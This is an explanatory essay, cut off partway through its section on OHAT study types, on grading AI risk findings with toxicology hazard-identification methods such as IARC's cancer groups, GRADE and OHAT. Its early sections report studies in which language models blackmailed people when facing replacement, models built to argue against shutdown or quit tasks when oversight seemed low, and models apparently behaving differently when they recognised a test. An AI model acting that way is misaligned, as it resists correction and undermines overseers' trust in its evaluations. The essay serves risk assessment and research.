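# Grading AI risk findings with the hazard-identification methods of toxicology and cancer research

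## What a hazard is, what a risk is, and why toxicologists grade evidence without trials

Hazard identification is the part of toxicology and cancer research that determines whether something can cause harm, before anyone estimates how much harm to expect. Several health agencies follow written rules for rating the evidence, combining the ratings and publishing a grade. The best known is the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which is part of the World Health Organization (WHO). People who study dangerous behaviour in AI models have a similar job.

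*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts a 2025 finding by Lynch and colleagues that language models in a test scenario resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. They did so even when the replacement model had the same goals. The finding raises two questions, whether this can happen and how often it will.

One genuine case is enough to show that a model can do something harmful, but it is much harder to establish how often it does. *TrustMI* (2026) ran a blackmail scenario with an explicit threat of replacement in six configurations, each at five settings. At the middle setting, one configuration produced harmful actions in 76% of runs and the other five produced none. Across settings, that one configuration's rate ranged from 8% to 92%. The zeros don't rule out harmful actions either, since the interval reported for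 each extends to 13.3%. Any figure for how often a model blackmails is therefore incomplete without the conditions. Toxicologists call something a hazard if it can cause harm, and use "risk" for how likely that harm is under given conditions.

IARC (2019), in the Preamble that sets out its procedures, defines a cancer hazard as an agent "capable of causing cancer". A cancer risk is "an estimate of the probability that cancer will occur" at some level of exposure to the hazard. ("Agent" is IARC's word for anything it reviews, including mixtures, foods and occupations such as painting. "Substance" is safer where AI agents are also under discussion.)

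The same definitions apply to harms other than cancer. A hazard is something that can cause harm under some conditions, however rare. Risk is the probability and severity of harm at a stated level of exposure. Exposure is contact with the hazard, and a full description of it includes who or what is exposed, how much, how often and for how long. The dose-response relationship is how the frequency or severity of an effect changes as exposure rises. A statement about a risk is incomplete unless it specifies the exposure, which a statement about a hazard can leave out.

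IARC identifies hazards even where the risks look low, because exposure may be slight but widespread and because nobody knows how high it is in many populations.

### Four steps from hazard to risk

A committee of the US National Research Council divided the work into four steps in 1983, in the National Academy of Sciences' *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*:

1. Hazard identification: can exposure to the substance raise the incidence of a disease at all?
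2. Dose-response assessment: how does the incidence change with the dose?
3. Exposure assessment: which people meet the substance, how intensely, how often and for how long?
4. Risk characterization: given those exposures and that dose-response relationship, how many cases should one expect, and how uncertain is the figure?

The fourth step combines the results of the second and third, so it needs no new science. An assessment can stop after the first step if it finds no harmful effect, or if an agency chooses or is legally required to act without further analysis. IARC does only the first step. Pearce, Blair and colleagues (2015) state in *IARC Monographs*, a defence of the agency's methods, that hazard identification does not predict the size of a cancer risk. According to IARC's *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2026), WHO headquarters is responsible for the full risk analysis.

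The same hazard can pose very different risks. Suppose a solvent causes cancer, and each part per million (ppm) of it in the air adds 1 in 1,000 to a person's lifetime chance of cancer. Two hundred people work in a factory where the air contains 10 ppm, and a million people live in the town downwind, where the air contains 0.001 ppm.

| | Factory | Town |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 200 | 1,000,000 |
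| Solvent in the air | 10 ppm | 0.001 ppm |
| Added lifetime risk per person | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected extra cancers | 2 | 1 |

The hazard is the same in both places, and so is any hazard grade an agency might give it. A worker's risk is 10,000 times a resident's, but the town should still expect half as many extra cancers as the factory, because each of its million residents has that tiny risk. This is why IARC evaluates exposures that look harmless for any one person.

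The town's figure is also the less certain of the two. It assumes that the dose-response relationship remains a straight line at low doses, where nobody has measured it. If the solvent had no effect below 0.1 ppm, the expected number of cases in the town would be zero. The National Academies' *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, the 1983 committee's chapter on method, shows the same problem by plotting five curves for one experiment on mice. All five may fit the experimental results equally well, but they can diverge substantially at the low doses regulators care about. Using more animals would hardly help. The largest study then on record used 24,000, and its designers aimed only to find the dose that raises tumour incidence by 1%, while regulators often worry about risks between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. IARC's experts may describe a dose-response relationship within the range of the data,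 but extending the curve to lower doses is outside their remit.

### Two words that people mix up

Even specialists still blur these old distinctions. The National Academies' *Science and Decisions* allows "risk" to mean a hazard, a probability, a consequence, or a combination of probability and severity. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) finds that AI authors use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. Safety engineers are stricter about the terms. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write that safety engineers usually identify the hazards and then assess the risk of each, and argue that developers of advanced AI should do the same.

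For almost half a century, the title of IARC's monograph series used the word "risk", although the series evaluates hazards. Soon after its founding in 1965, IARC began to receive requests for lists of known and suspected human carcinogens. An advisory committee recommended a compendium in 1970, and in 1971 IARC's Governing Council resolved to prepare "monographs on the evaluation of carcinogenic risk of chemicals to man". That phrase became the series title, and the first volume appeared in 1972. The series later expanded to include complex mixtures and occupational exposures, and in 1988 IARC dropped "of chemicals" from the title but kept "risk". An earlier version of IARC's Preamble tried to clarify this by describing the series as an exercise in evaluating hazards "despite the historical presence of the word 'risks' in the title".

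In 2019, IARC corrected the title of its Monographs, changing "evaluation of carcinogenic risks" to "identification of carcinogenic hazards". The new Preamble, dated that January, came from an advisory group that had met the year before (IARC, 2019). The programme had been identifying hazards all along, but the old title could understandably lead readers to take a grade as a risk estimate.

### Evidence without trials

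Researchers usually find out what a treatment does to people by running a randomized trial. They assign the treatment by chance, so that the groups are otherwise alike on average and a later difference in health is evidence that the treatment caused it. Patients may agree to such a trial of a new drug because they stand to benefit, but researchers may not run one with a suspected poison. The 1983 committee said that ethics rule out deliberate experiments on people, and that the long delay before a cancer appears makes it hard to learn even from exposures that happen anyway.

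Agencies therefore rely on three kinds of evidence, called evidence streams: studies of people, studies of animals and studies of mechanism. Reviewers rate each stream separately before combining them.

In an observational study, researchers record exposures that people already have and compare their health. The 1983 committee considered well-conducted studies of this kind the most convincing evidence about human risk. But people exposed to a substance often differ in other ways from people who are not, and one of those differences may be the real cause, which is called confounding. Researchers also have to reconstruct the exposure. *Establishing environmental causes of childhood cancer* (Pasqual, Kunzmann and colleagues, 2026) describes how studies did this for gasoline and acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, the most common cancer in children. Some studies asked parents about past exposure,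 but the parents of a sick child may remember differently from other parents. Other studies used the distance from the child's home to a service station, which doesn't depend on memory, and found more leukaemia within 150 metres, but most of them counted all childhood leukaemias together. IARC's experts called the evidence for acute lymphoblastic leukaemia "limited".

Animal experiments can be randomized, but they use a different species and usually a much higher dose. In the standard design of 1983, one group of rats or mice received the highest dose it could tolerate, a second group half of that, and a third none. The high dose makes the test more sensitive. If a substance gave tumours to one animal in 1,000, about 19 of every 20 groups of 50 animals would have no tumours from it, and the experimenters would wrongly conclude that it was harmless. Critics reply that a very high dose may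 overwhelm the body's ability to break down a poison, and so cause tumours that an ordinary dose never would. The committee found animal tests generally reliable for showing whether a substance can cause cancer, but they are a much weaker guide to how many people will get it.

Mechanistic studies look at what a substance does in the body or in cells, such as whether it causes mutations. The tests can be quick and cheap. In 1983 the committee thought a positive mutation test was rarely, if ever, enough to call a substance a carcinogen without a supporting animal study. Since 1991, IARC has given strong mechanistic evidence a growing role in its evaluations.

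Firm conclusions are still possible. The 1983 report counted fewer than 30 substances with a definite link to human cancer, and by October 2026 IARC had placed 135 in Group 1 ("carcinogenic to humans"). Diethylstilbestrol, a drug that some women took during pregnancy, is an example of strong observational evidence. Some of their daughters developed a tumour of the vagina or cervix that is very rare at young ages, and that rarity strengthened the evidence.

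GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), the rating system of clinical medicine, looks at study design first. Morgan, Thayer and colleagues (2016) explain in *GRADE* that a body of randomized trials starts at "high" and a body of observational studies at "low"; the other ratings are "moderate" and "very low". Reviewers then lower the rating for faults such as bias or inconsistent results, or raise it for reasons such as a very large effect. There is a reason for the low start, since confounding can remain even after careful adjustment. But where nobody can run a trial, every study of people starts at "low", however good it is, and a reader may easily take "low" to mean "probably harmless". *Occupational Benzene Exposure and Risk of Male Genital Cancers*, a review that used GRADE, warns that this default may undervalue workplace studies. The WHO adapted GRADE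 for its noise guidelines because observational studies are usually the only research available, as *Development of the WHO Environmental Noise Guidelines for the European Region* records. The Navigation Guide, a review method built for environmental health, gives such studies a different starting point.

### Kinds of AI evidence

Unlike toxicologists, AI researchers can randomly assign a model to any condition they like and run it repeatedly. But they mostly lack a way to connect those conditions with ordinary use. A demonstration is a published result showing that a model behaved dangerously at least once under described conditions. How much we can learn from it about ordinary use depends on where it came from.

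Some demonstrations, including the blackmail test, come from a contrived scenario, a test situation that researchers build to make a dangerous behaviour possible or tempting. A contrived scenario is roughly like the highest tolerable dose in a rat study, in that it makes a rare effect easier to see but leaves the everyday rate unknown. Results also vary with the scenario. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) detected risky behaviour in about 57% of cases on average in scenarios modelled on game theory, and in about 29% in scenarios that tested the models' awareness of their situation. The paper suggests that models probably recognized the second kind as tests and adjusted, so the lower figure need not mean a lower risk. It also cautions against taking any of its rates as the risk profile of AI products, which usually have filters, monitoring and human oversight that the tests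 left out.

In AI research, a model organism is a model that researchers train to have a dangerous trait so that they can study it. Biologists use the term for species such as the mouse. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes five, all built on the small language model Qwen3-8B. One argues against shutting AI systems down, and another stops partway through a list of tasks. Each shows its trait only when its instructions suggest that oversight is low. Each has a control model trained on the same user prompts but with well-behaved answers.

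That pairing resembles dosed and undosed mice, except that the mouse experiment tests whether the substance causes tumours, whereas here the researchers put the trait in themselves. Finding it afterwards is therefore no evidence that ordinary training would produce it. Some model organisms do test a cause. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) includes models with "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broad misbehaviour. This is evidence of a hazard in the training data, but it doesn't measure how often the models people use misbehave in this way.

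*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that showing a system can complete a task is weak evidence about when it will attempt the task, or whether its deployment would let the harm follow. Those questions require deployment evidence, which consists of records of how AI systems behaved in real use, such as incident reports and monitored traffic. Deployment evidence is the closest AI equivalent to observational studies of people, and it has a similar weakness because researchers have to work out the exposure. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), on AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, recommends stating the unit behind any rate in tests, such as an episode, a distance or an hour of operation. It adds that a test without a collision does not establish a collision rate of zero on the road. Incident counts need the same care. Ten incidents in a thousand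 sessions would be alarming and ten in a billion much less so, but a list of incidents alone does not include the number of sessions.

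## How IARC places a substance in Group 1, 2A, 2B or 3

IARC sorts the substances it reviews into four groups. Group 1 is "carcinogenic to humans", Group 2A "probably carcinogenic to humans", Group 2B "possibly carcinogenic to humans" and Group 3 "not classifiable as to its carcinogenicity to humans". A panel of outside scientists, the Working Group, chooses the group using the criteria in IARC's *Preamble* (2019). The scientists rate each of the three evidence streams, then use a table to convert the ratings into a group.

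### Choosing a substance

About every five years, IARC convenes a separate Advisory Group to recommend substances for review. Scientists, government agencies and, since 2003, members of the public can nominate substances. IARC's *Update on the Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2026) lists the group's two main criteria: people must be exposed to the substance, and there must be some evidence or suspicion that it causes cancer.

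IARC then picks substances from the recommended list, though it can add one if a new hazard needs a quick evaluation. WHO headquarters has three weeks to comment before IARC announces a review. WHO can ask IARC to drop a substance if WHO has just assessed the risk, or is about to, and believes another evaluation would add nothing. IARC's Director makes the final decision.

IARC mostly reviews substances already suspected of causing cancer, so the share it places in Group 1 cannot be used to estimate the share of all chemicals that cause cancer.

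Cannabis smoking is the latest agent to go through the process. The Advisory Group had given it high priority, according to IARC's newsletter (2025). IARC announced the review on 20 October 2025 in its *Volume 143 Preliminary List of Agents* (2025), closed the call for experts on 16 December and accepted data until 10 October 2026. The Working Group met from 3 to 10 November, and by 4 December newspapers were reporting a Group 2A classification. The classification applies only to smoking. Cazeneuve (2026), in *Fumar cannabis es “probablemente cancerígeno”, según una nueva revisión de la OMS*, notes that the review did not cover oils, extracts or medicinal cannabis products.

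### The Working Group and conflicts of interest

Members of a Working Group have usually published research on the substance or on the cancers it may cause. IARC counts this as expertise and looks instead for conflicts of interest such as money from a manufacturer. Before inviting candidates, it asks them to declare their financial interests, employment, consulting, paid work as an expert witness, research funding and public statements on the subject. About two months before the meeting, it publishes the participants' names with a summary of their interests, so that outsiders can point out anything missing. Nobody may lobby the participants. IARC also expects members to avoid paid work related to the substance until the full volume is published.

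An expert with a conflict of interest can still attend as an "Invited Specialist". Invited Specialists may join the discussion and help write the section on exposure, but they may not describe or interpret the cancer data or take part in the grading. Representatives of health agencies and observers may speak only when the chairs allow it. IARC staff search the literature and help with drafts, but during the grading they may only explain the Preamble.

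In autumn 2025, 22 scientists from 12 countries graded three pesticides for IARC. The published summary, *Carcinogenicity of atrazine, alachlor, and vinclozolin* (2025), lists the interests of people employed by Syngenta, BASF and Bayer. Syngenta sells products containing the substances under review. Under IARC's rules, people with such interests can attend the meeting but can't grade the substances.

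Members may have to judge their own studies, so IARC requires someone with no connection to a study to write or review its summary and to lead the discussion. But a member who wrote the study still helps decide the final grade.

### The eight-day meeting

Much of the work happens before the Working Group meets in Lyon. IARC's staff search the scientific databases and screen titles and abstracts. The Working Group checks the screening, reads the remaining studies, assesses their quality and prepares drafts.

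The Working Group may generally use only studies that journals have published or accepted, along with other public documents, such as government reports and doctoral theses, that give enough detail to judge the methods. Companies often hold unpublished tests of pesticides and drugs, so IARC invites regulators and companies to make these tests public in time for the review. The Working Group must leave out any that remain private, so IARC and a regulator may grade the same substance on different evidence, as happened with glyphosate.

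The meeting lasts about eight days. The scientists first work in four subgroups, on exposure, cancer in humans, cancer in animals and mechanisms. Each subgroup revises its drafts, and the last three each propose a rating for their evidence. Then all the scientists meet to review the drafts and ratings, and adopt or change them. The chair proposes an overall group for the substance.

The Working Group aims for consensus, which IARC defines as broad agreement but not necessarily unanimity. The chair can poll the members if agreement is in doubt, and the published evaluation may summarize a minority view. IARC does not release the working drafts because it thinks they would mislead readers about what the group finally agreed. Outsiders can therefore read the reasons for a grade but cannot follow the debate that led to it.

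A short summary usually appears in *The Lancet Oncology* two to four weeks after the meeting. IARC aims to publish the full volume within about nine months, but the volume on PFOA and PFOS, two industrial chemicals, took 15 months and came out in February 2025, according to AIHA's *IARC Publishes Monograph on Two PFAS* (2025).

### Rating the studies of people

There are four possible ratings for the human evidence:

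- **Sufficient:** the studies establish that the substance causes cancer in humans. They show a positive association, and the Working Group can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence.
- **Limited:** the studies show a positive association and a causal explanation is credible, but the Working Group cannot rule out chance, bias or confounding.
- **Inadequate:** the studies are too poor, too inconsistent or too imprecise to support a conclusion either way, or there are none.
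- **Evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity:** several high-quality studies cover the full range of exposures that people are known to encounter, and consistently show no positive association at any level.

Suppose several good studies find 30% more bladder cancer among workers who used a solvent, with enough cases to make chance an unlikely explanation. If the workers smoked more than other people and the studies did not record smoking, smoking might account for the whole difference, and IARC would rate the evidence "limited". If later studies found the same excess among workers who had never smoked, the rating could rise to "sufficient". Even a "limited" rating requires a credible case that the substance causes cancer.

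No formula sets how many studies are enough, but one study of one population almost never is. The Working Group gives more weight to a large effect, because confounding is less likely to produce one. It also looks for consistent results across different kinds of study, and for a cancer rate that rises with exposure or falls after exposure stops. The only absolute requirement is that the exposure came before the cancer.

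Doctors' reports of individual cases are occasionally compelling by themselves. IARC's example is aristolochic acid, which occurs in certain plants. Exposure to those plants was unusual and the risk was high, so a cluster of cases was hard to explain any other way.

The rating for lack of carcinogenicity is very hard to earn. Studies often report relative risk, the cancer rate among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people, so 1 means no difference. For this rating, the studies must have narrow confidence intervals with an upper limit below or close to 1. They also need long follow-up, because a cancer may appear more than 20 years after the first exposure, and IARC does not accept periods much shorter than about 30 years as evidence of safety. Even then, the rating applies only to the cancers, populations and exposures studied, and IARC says nobody can ever rule out a very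 small risk.

### Rating the studies of animals

For animals, "sufficient" means that the substance causes cancer in the animals tested. The substance must increase the incidence of malignant tumours, or of an appropriate combination of benign and malignant ones. The increase must appear in at least one of these ways:

- in two or more species;
- in two or more independent studies of one species, carried out at different times, in different laboratories or under different protocols;
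- in both sexes of one species in a single well-conducted study, ideally one that follows Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), a formal quality standard;
- exceptionally, in one sex of one species in a single study, if the tumours are very unusual in their number, site, type or age at onset, or if there are marked findings at several sites.

The basic rule requires two species or two independent studies because a single experiment can go wrong unnoticed. The exceptions accept one experiment if its result is hard to dismiss.

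Evidence is limited if it suggests an effect but falls short of these criteria. For example, the substance may cause only benign tumours, or make tumours appear earlier without giving them to more animals. Evidence is inadequate if the studies have major flaws or nobody has done any. A rating of evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity requires well-conducted studies in both sexes of at least two species. This is a higher standard than for a positive result, because one good study in one species can be enough to establish that a substance causes tumours.

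IARC counts tumours in rats as evidence against a substance because most human carcinogens that researchers have tested adequately in animals caused cancer in at least one species. This doesn't prove the converse, as IARC acknowledges, because many substances that cause cancer in rats might be harmless to people. IARC still considers it plausible that a substance with sufficient animal evidence is a hazard to humans, and treats it as a potential hazard unless there is good reason to think otherwise. The tumours need not appear in the same organ in both species.

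### Rating the mechanistic evidence

Mechanistic evidence can be strong, limited or inadequate. "Strong" refers to the quality and consistency of the evidence, and has nothing to do with how potent the substance is. The evidence can be strong on three different topics:

- **Class:** the substance belongs, because of how it works, to a class with at least one member that IARC has already called carcinogenic or probably carcinogenic.
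- **Key characteristics:** the substance has properties that known human carcinogens tend to show.
- **Irrelevance to humans:** the substance causes tumours in animals by a mechanism that does not operate in people.

When the evidence for key characteristics is strong, the Working Group also states its source, which can determine the substance's final group. The evidence may come from exposed humans (for instance, changes in their blood), from human primary cells or tissues, which are taken directly from people, or from experimental systems such as laboratory animals.

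Smith and colleagues published the list of key characteristics in 2016, after looking at what the Group 1 carcinogens in the first 100 volumes had in common. A carcinogen may have only one of the ten properties or several of them:

1. It is electrophilic, or the body can convert it into something that is. Electrophilic molecules attract electrons and can bind to DNA and proteins.
2. It is genotoxic, which means that it damages DNA.
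3. It alters DNA repair or makes the genome unstable.
4. It causes epigenetic alterations, which change how active genes are without changing their sequence.
5. It causes oxidative stress, a build-up of reactive oxygen molecules that can damage cells.
6. It causes chronic inflammation.
7. It suppresses the immune system.
8. It changes the effects of receptors, such as those through which hormones act.
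9. It makes cells immortal, so that they go on dividing past their normal limit.
10. It alters how cells multiply or die, or their supply of nutrients.

For each of the following substances, evidence of one property influenced IARC's classification. Ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilize medical equipment, is genotoxic. Etoposide, a chemotherapy drug, alters DNA repair. The most toxic of the dioxins acts through a receptor.

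The list also has a weakness, because it was based on known carcinogens, and a property that most carcinogens share is informative only if non-carcinogens usually lack it. Non-carcinogens can also cause oxidative stress, so IARC tells its Working Groups to be cautious about evidence of it unless the substance also shows other key characteristics.

Before 2016, Working Groups had no generally accepted way to search for mechanistic studies, and they covered different topics. The list gave them all the same ten questions. The advisory group behind the 2019 Preamble also recommended more emphasis on mechanistic evidence, according to IARC (2019).

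### Combining the three ratings

The table below restates IARC's rules. A substance belongs to the group in the first row that fits it. "Strong" describes the evidence that a substance has key characteristics of carcinogens, unless the row mentions a class. The animal rating is based only on tumours whose mechanism might operate in humans.

| Cancer in humans | Cancer in animals | Mechanistic evidence | Group |
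|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Any rating | Any rating | 1 |
| Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong in exposed humans | 1 |
| Limited | Sufficient | Anything weaker | 2A |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong in any system | 2A |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong in human cells or tissues | 2A |
| Limited or inadequate | Any rating | Strong evidence of belonging to a class with a known or probable carcinogen | 2A |
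| Limited | Less than sufficient | Limited or inadequate | 2B |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong only in experimental systems, limited or inadequate | 2B |
| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong in any system | 2B |
| Any other combination | | | 3 |

Most of the table follows from counting how many of three findings a substance has: at least limited evidence in humans, sufficient evidence in animals, and strong evidence of key characteristics. One is generally enough for Group 2B. Two are enough for Group 2A, provided that at least one involves exposed humans or human cells or tissues. A substance with sufficient human evidence goes into Group 1, regardless of the other evidence.

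The reports on cannabis fit this count. Twenty experts from ten countries found limited evidence that smoking it causes testicular cancer, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Smoking weed is 'probably carcinogenic' to humans, WHO research agency says*. That evidence alone would have led to Group 2B. But Dunya News' *Cannabis smoking probably causes cancer, WHO research agency says* (2026) adds that IARC also cited cancer-related biological changes, which suggests that the mechanistic evidence helped raise the grade.

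In exceptional cases, the Working Group can depart from the table if it gives a clear reason. The table is therefore a strong guide, but it doesn't replace the scientists' judgement, most of which they have already used in setting the three ratings.

### Three less obvious routes

A substance can enter Group 1 even if studies of cancer in people are inconclusive or do not exist. This requires sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in animals and strong evidence that it shows key characteristics of carcinogens in exposed humans, meaning that people's bodies respond to it in ways typical of a carcinogen. IARC therefore doesn't have to wait decades for enough people to develop cancer. But in these cases nobody has directly shown an increase in human cancers, and someone who reads only "carcinogenic to humans" would not know that.

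IARC can place a substance in Group 2A because of its mechanistic class, even if no cancer study has tested the substance itself. Suppose the body converts several dyes into the same known carcinogen. If strong evidence showed that it also converted a new dye into that carcinogen, IARC could classify the new dye as probably carcinogenic. Because this inference depends on how similar the substances are, IARC requires strong evidence of shared biology and doesn't rely on similar chemical formulas alone.

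Mechanistic evidence can also lower a classification. Male rats make a protein that people do not. Some chemicals bind to it, the protein builds up in the kidneys, and the damage can lead to tumours. Such tumours are a poor reason to expect cancer in humans. If there is strong evidence that a mechanism of this kind does not operate in people, the Working Group excludes those tumours and judges whether the remaining ones are still sufficient evidence of cancer in animals. If they are not, the substance goes into Group 2B when there is limited evidence in humans, and into Group 3 when the other streams of evidence add nothing.

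IARC used such evidence to raise and lower classifications even before it adopted the current rules. In a list of its classifications, IARC (2019) notes that "other relevant data" helped raise phenacetin, a painkiller, to Group 1 and lower amitrole, a weedkiller, to Group 3.

### PFOA and PFOS

Perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA) and perfluorooctanesulfonic acid (PFOS) are closely related chemicals that hardly break down in the environment. Manufacturers have used PFOA in coatings that make carpets, textiles and food packaging resistant to stains, oil and water. A Working Group evaluated both chemicals in November 2023 and put them in different groups. The ratings appear in IARC's *Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) and Perfluorooctanesulfonic Acid (PFOS)* (2025):

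| | Cancer in humans | Cancer in animals | Mechanistic evidence | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFOA | Limited | Sufficient | Strong in exposed humans | 1 |
| PFOS | Inadequate | Limited | Strong in exposed humans | 2B |

The human evidence for PFOA was limited for renal cell carcinoma (a kidney cancer) and testicular cancer. The animal evidence was sufficient because tumours had increased in both sexes of one species in a study that followed Good Laboratory Practice. The mechanistic evidence was strong because PFOA caused epigenetic alterations and suppressed the immune system in exposed people. IARC placed PFOA in Group 1 because sufficient animal evidence combined with strong mechanistic evidence in exposed humans meets the criteria for that group.

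PFOA would be in Group 1 even if the human evidence had been rated inadequate instead of limited. The other two ratings were both necessary for Group 1. PFOA would have been in Group 2A if the animal evidence had been only limited, or if the strong mechanistic evidence had come only from cells and animals.

PFOS had mechanistic evidence as strong as PFOA's, but its human and animal evidence were both too weak for a higher group, so it went into Group 2B. One more convincing animal study could make the animal evidence sufficient, which would move PFOS directly to Group 1 if nothing else changed. The gap between the two chemicals' classifications depends mainly on whether the animal evidence for PFOS is limited or sufficient, so it is a poor measure of how much more dangerous one is than the other.

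PFOA had been in Group 2B since 2014. It was just as dangerous then as in 2023, but scientists knew less about it. *Carcinogenicity of perfluorooctanoic acid and perfluorooctanesulfonic acid*, the summary of the meeting, notes that by 2023 there were many new studies of people, animals and mechanisms. The Working Group also did its own analysis, comparing rates of surgery to remove testicles across areas of the Veneto region of Italy.

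*Understanding IARC's PFOA and PFOS carcinogenicity assessments (2024)*, a commentary in a toxicology journal, argues that the Working Group overstated the evidence for both chemicals. It calls the associations in people weak and inconsistent, and also questions the animal findings. Under the decision table, PFOA's place in Group 1 depends on its animal and mechanistic ratings, so a successful challenge to either would remove it from that group, while weak human evidence would not.

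### What the groups do not mean

The words "probably" and "possibly" only rank the strength of the evidence, with "probably" above "possibly". They have no numbers attached, so Group 2A does not mean that a substance has, say, a 70% chance of being a carcinogen, or that it causes cancer in a certain share of the people exposed.

The groups do not rank substances by how much cancer they cause, which is why processed meat and tobacco smoke can both be in Group 1. A substance could be in Group 2B because its studies were poorer, yet cause more cancers than one in Group 1 if it were more potent or more people were exposed to it.

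Group 3 is the easiest group to misread. A substance may be there because the studies are poor, because it caused tumours in animals only through a mechanism that people do not have, or because careful research found no effect. IARC warns that a Group 3 classification is not a finding that a substance is safe, and that it often means there are significant gaps in research.

IARC once had a Group 4 for substances that were "probably not carcinogenic to humans". An archived list covering Volumes 1 to 117 includes 998 classified substances, and only caprolactam, a raw material for nylon, was in Group 4. IARC removed the group when it revised the Preamble in 2019. If a substance shows no sign of causing cancer in good studies, the Working Group now puts it in Group 3 and may add a sentence saying that it has been well studied and shows no evidence of carcinogenic activity.

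The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical manufacturers, lists the removal among the main shortcomings of the revised Preamble. It has a commercial interest in a category that would clear its members' products, but the complaint has some merit because the group number alone no longer distinguishes a thoroughly studied substance from one that scientists have barely looked at. The optional sentence does, but people who see only the number will miss it. Still, the old category gave those people little help, because it contained only one of the almost one thousand substances classified.

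### Current numbers and recent changes

IARC's online database gave these totals in July 2026:

| Group | Volumes 1 to 117 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 119 | 135 |
| 2A | 81 | 98 |
| 2B | 292 | 329 |
| 3 | 505 | 498 |
| 4 | 1 | Abolished |

Adding cannabis smoking should bring the number of substances in Group 2A to 99. Nearly half of all substances are in Group 3, although that group has shrunk slightly while the others have grown.

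IARC has used the 2019 version of the Preamble since Volume 124 and made no changes to it in 2025 or 2026. IARC (2018) says it updates the document about every ten years, so the next revision would normally come towards the end of the decade.

IARC revised its 2018 procedure for working with WHO headquarters. The new version includes the three-week comment period and sets out three ways to announce a grade. IARC can publish it without approaching the media, run a press campaign, or make a joint announcement with WHO when a risk assessment is also available or imminent. The criteria and the decision table did not change. Mary Schubauer-Berigan, who heads the IARC branch responsible for the Monographs, told the agency's Governing Council in May 2026 that the update was "procedural and not methodological".

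IARC's *Minutes of the Fourth Meeting* (2026) record that several countries supported the new procedure, but the United States was not prepared to adopt it and asked for another year. Its representative objected to duplicate reviews of food safety and worried that the public might mistake IARC's announcements for conclusions about risk. The Council could not agree to endorse the procedure, so it only "took note" of the progress.

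The programme is also losing US funding. The National Cancer Institute has supported the Monographs since 1982 and the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences since 1992, but IARC now lists 2026 as the final year of both grants.

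## How OHAT and the Navigation Guide rate a body of evidence

IARC grades only cancer hazards. In the United States, the Office of Health Assessment and Translation (OHAT) grades other kinds of hazards, such as damage to fertility. OHAT is part of the National Toxicology Program at the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS). It is now called the Health Assessment and Translation Group, according to NIEHS's *The OHAT approach to assessing risk of bias*, but most people still use the old name. OHAT's rules are in the National Toxicology Program's *Handbook for Conducting a Literature-Based Health Assessment Using OHAT Approach* (2019).

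OHAT adapted GRADE, the rating system of clinical medicine, for observational and animal studies. Since 2012 its reviewers have followed seven steps:

1. Formulate the question and write a protocol.
2. Search for studies and select the relevant ones.
3. Extract the data.
4. Assess each study's risk of bias.
5. Synthesize the evidence and rate confidence in it.
6. Translate the confidence ratings into levels of evidence.
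7. Combine the human and animal evidence into a hazard category.

An IARC Working Group decides in a single judgement whether the human evidence is "sufficient" or "limited". OHAT splits that judgement into many smaller ones and records the reason for each, so an outsider who disagrees with the result can find which of them they dispute.

### Steps 1 to 4: the question and the studies

Suppose OHAT wants to know whether a wood preservative damages hearing. The reviewers state the question in four parts, called PECO: the population (people or laboratory mammals), the exposure (the preservative), the comparator (people or animals with less exposure or none) and the outcome (hearing loss). They then write a protocol that sets the search terms, the grounds for excluding a study and the rating method in advance. Without a protocol, reviewers could choose rules that favour the answer they expect,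 perhaps without noticing.

The search finds 2,000 papers, and nine studies pass the screening. Four are cohort studies, each of which tested the hearing of a few hundred workers and retested it ten years later. Three are cross-sectional surveys, which measured people's hearing and the level of the preservative in their blood on the same day. The other two are experiments on rats. The reviewers copy the details of every study into a standard form. OHAT expects this to take one and a half to three and a half hours per study.

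Next they assess the risk of bias, the chance that some feature of a study has systematically skewed its result. OHAT has 11 questions for this, and reviewers use the ones that suit the type of study. For example, they ask whether the researchers assigned rats to doses at random, or whether a cohort study accounted for confounding. The answers range from "definitely low" to "definitely high" risk. If a paper doesn't mention a precaution and its authors can't supply the information, the answer is "probably high". Two reviewers work separately, and if they still disagree after discussion, the team adopts the more cautious answer.

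In the example, all four cohort studies accounted for noise at work, the obvious confounder. But three of them lost a third of their workers before the second hearing test. Neither rat paper mentions random assignment or says whether the people who tested the rats knew which ones had received the preservative.

### Step 5: how much confidence the evidence deserves

The reviewers group the studies by design and give each group an initial confidence, the rating it starts with before they move it down or up. Four features of the design determine it:

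- **Controlled exposure:** the researchers decided who received the substance.
- **Exposure before outcome:** the study shows that the exposure came first.
- **Individual outcome data:** the researchers recorded the health of each person or animal, and not just the average for a population.
- **Comparison group:** the study includes people or animals with less exposure or none.

A study with all four features starts at "high", and each missing feature generally lowers the starting rating by one level. The table shows which features each type of study usually has.

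| Study type | Controlled exposure | Exposure came first | Individual data | Comparison group | Initial confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human controlled trial | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | High |
| Animal experiment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | High |
| Cohort | No | Varies | Yes | Yes | Low to moderate |
| Case-control | No | Varies | Yes | Yes | Low to moderate |
| Cross-sectional | No | No | Yes | Yes | Low |
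| Ecological | No | Varies | Varies | Yes | Very low to moderate |
| Case report or series | No | Varies | Yes | No | Very low to low |

(A case-control study compares people who have a disease with people who don't. An ecological study compares whole populations, such as towns.)

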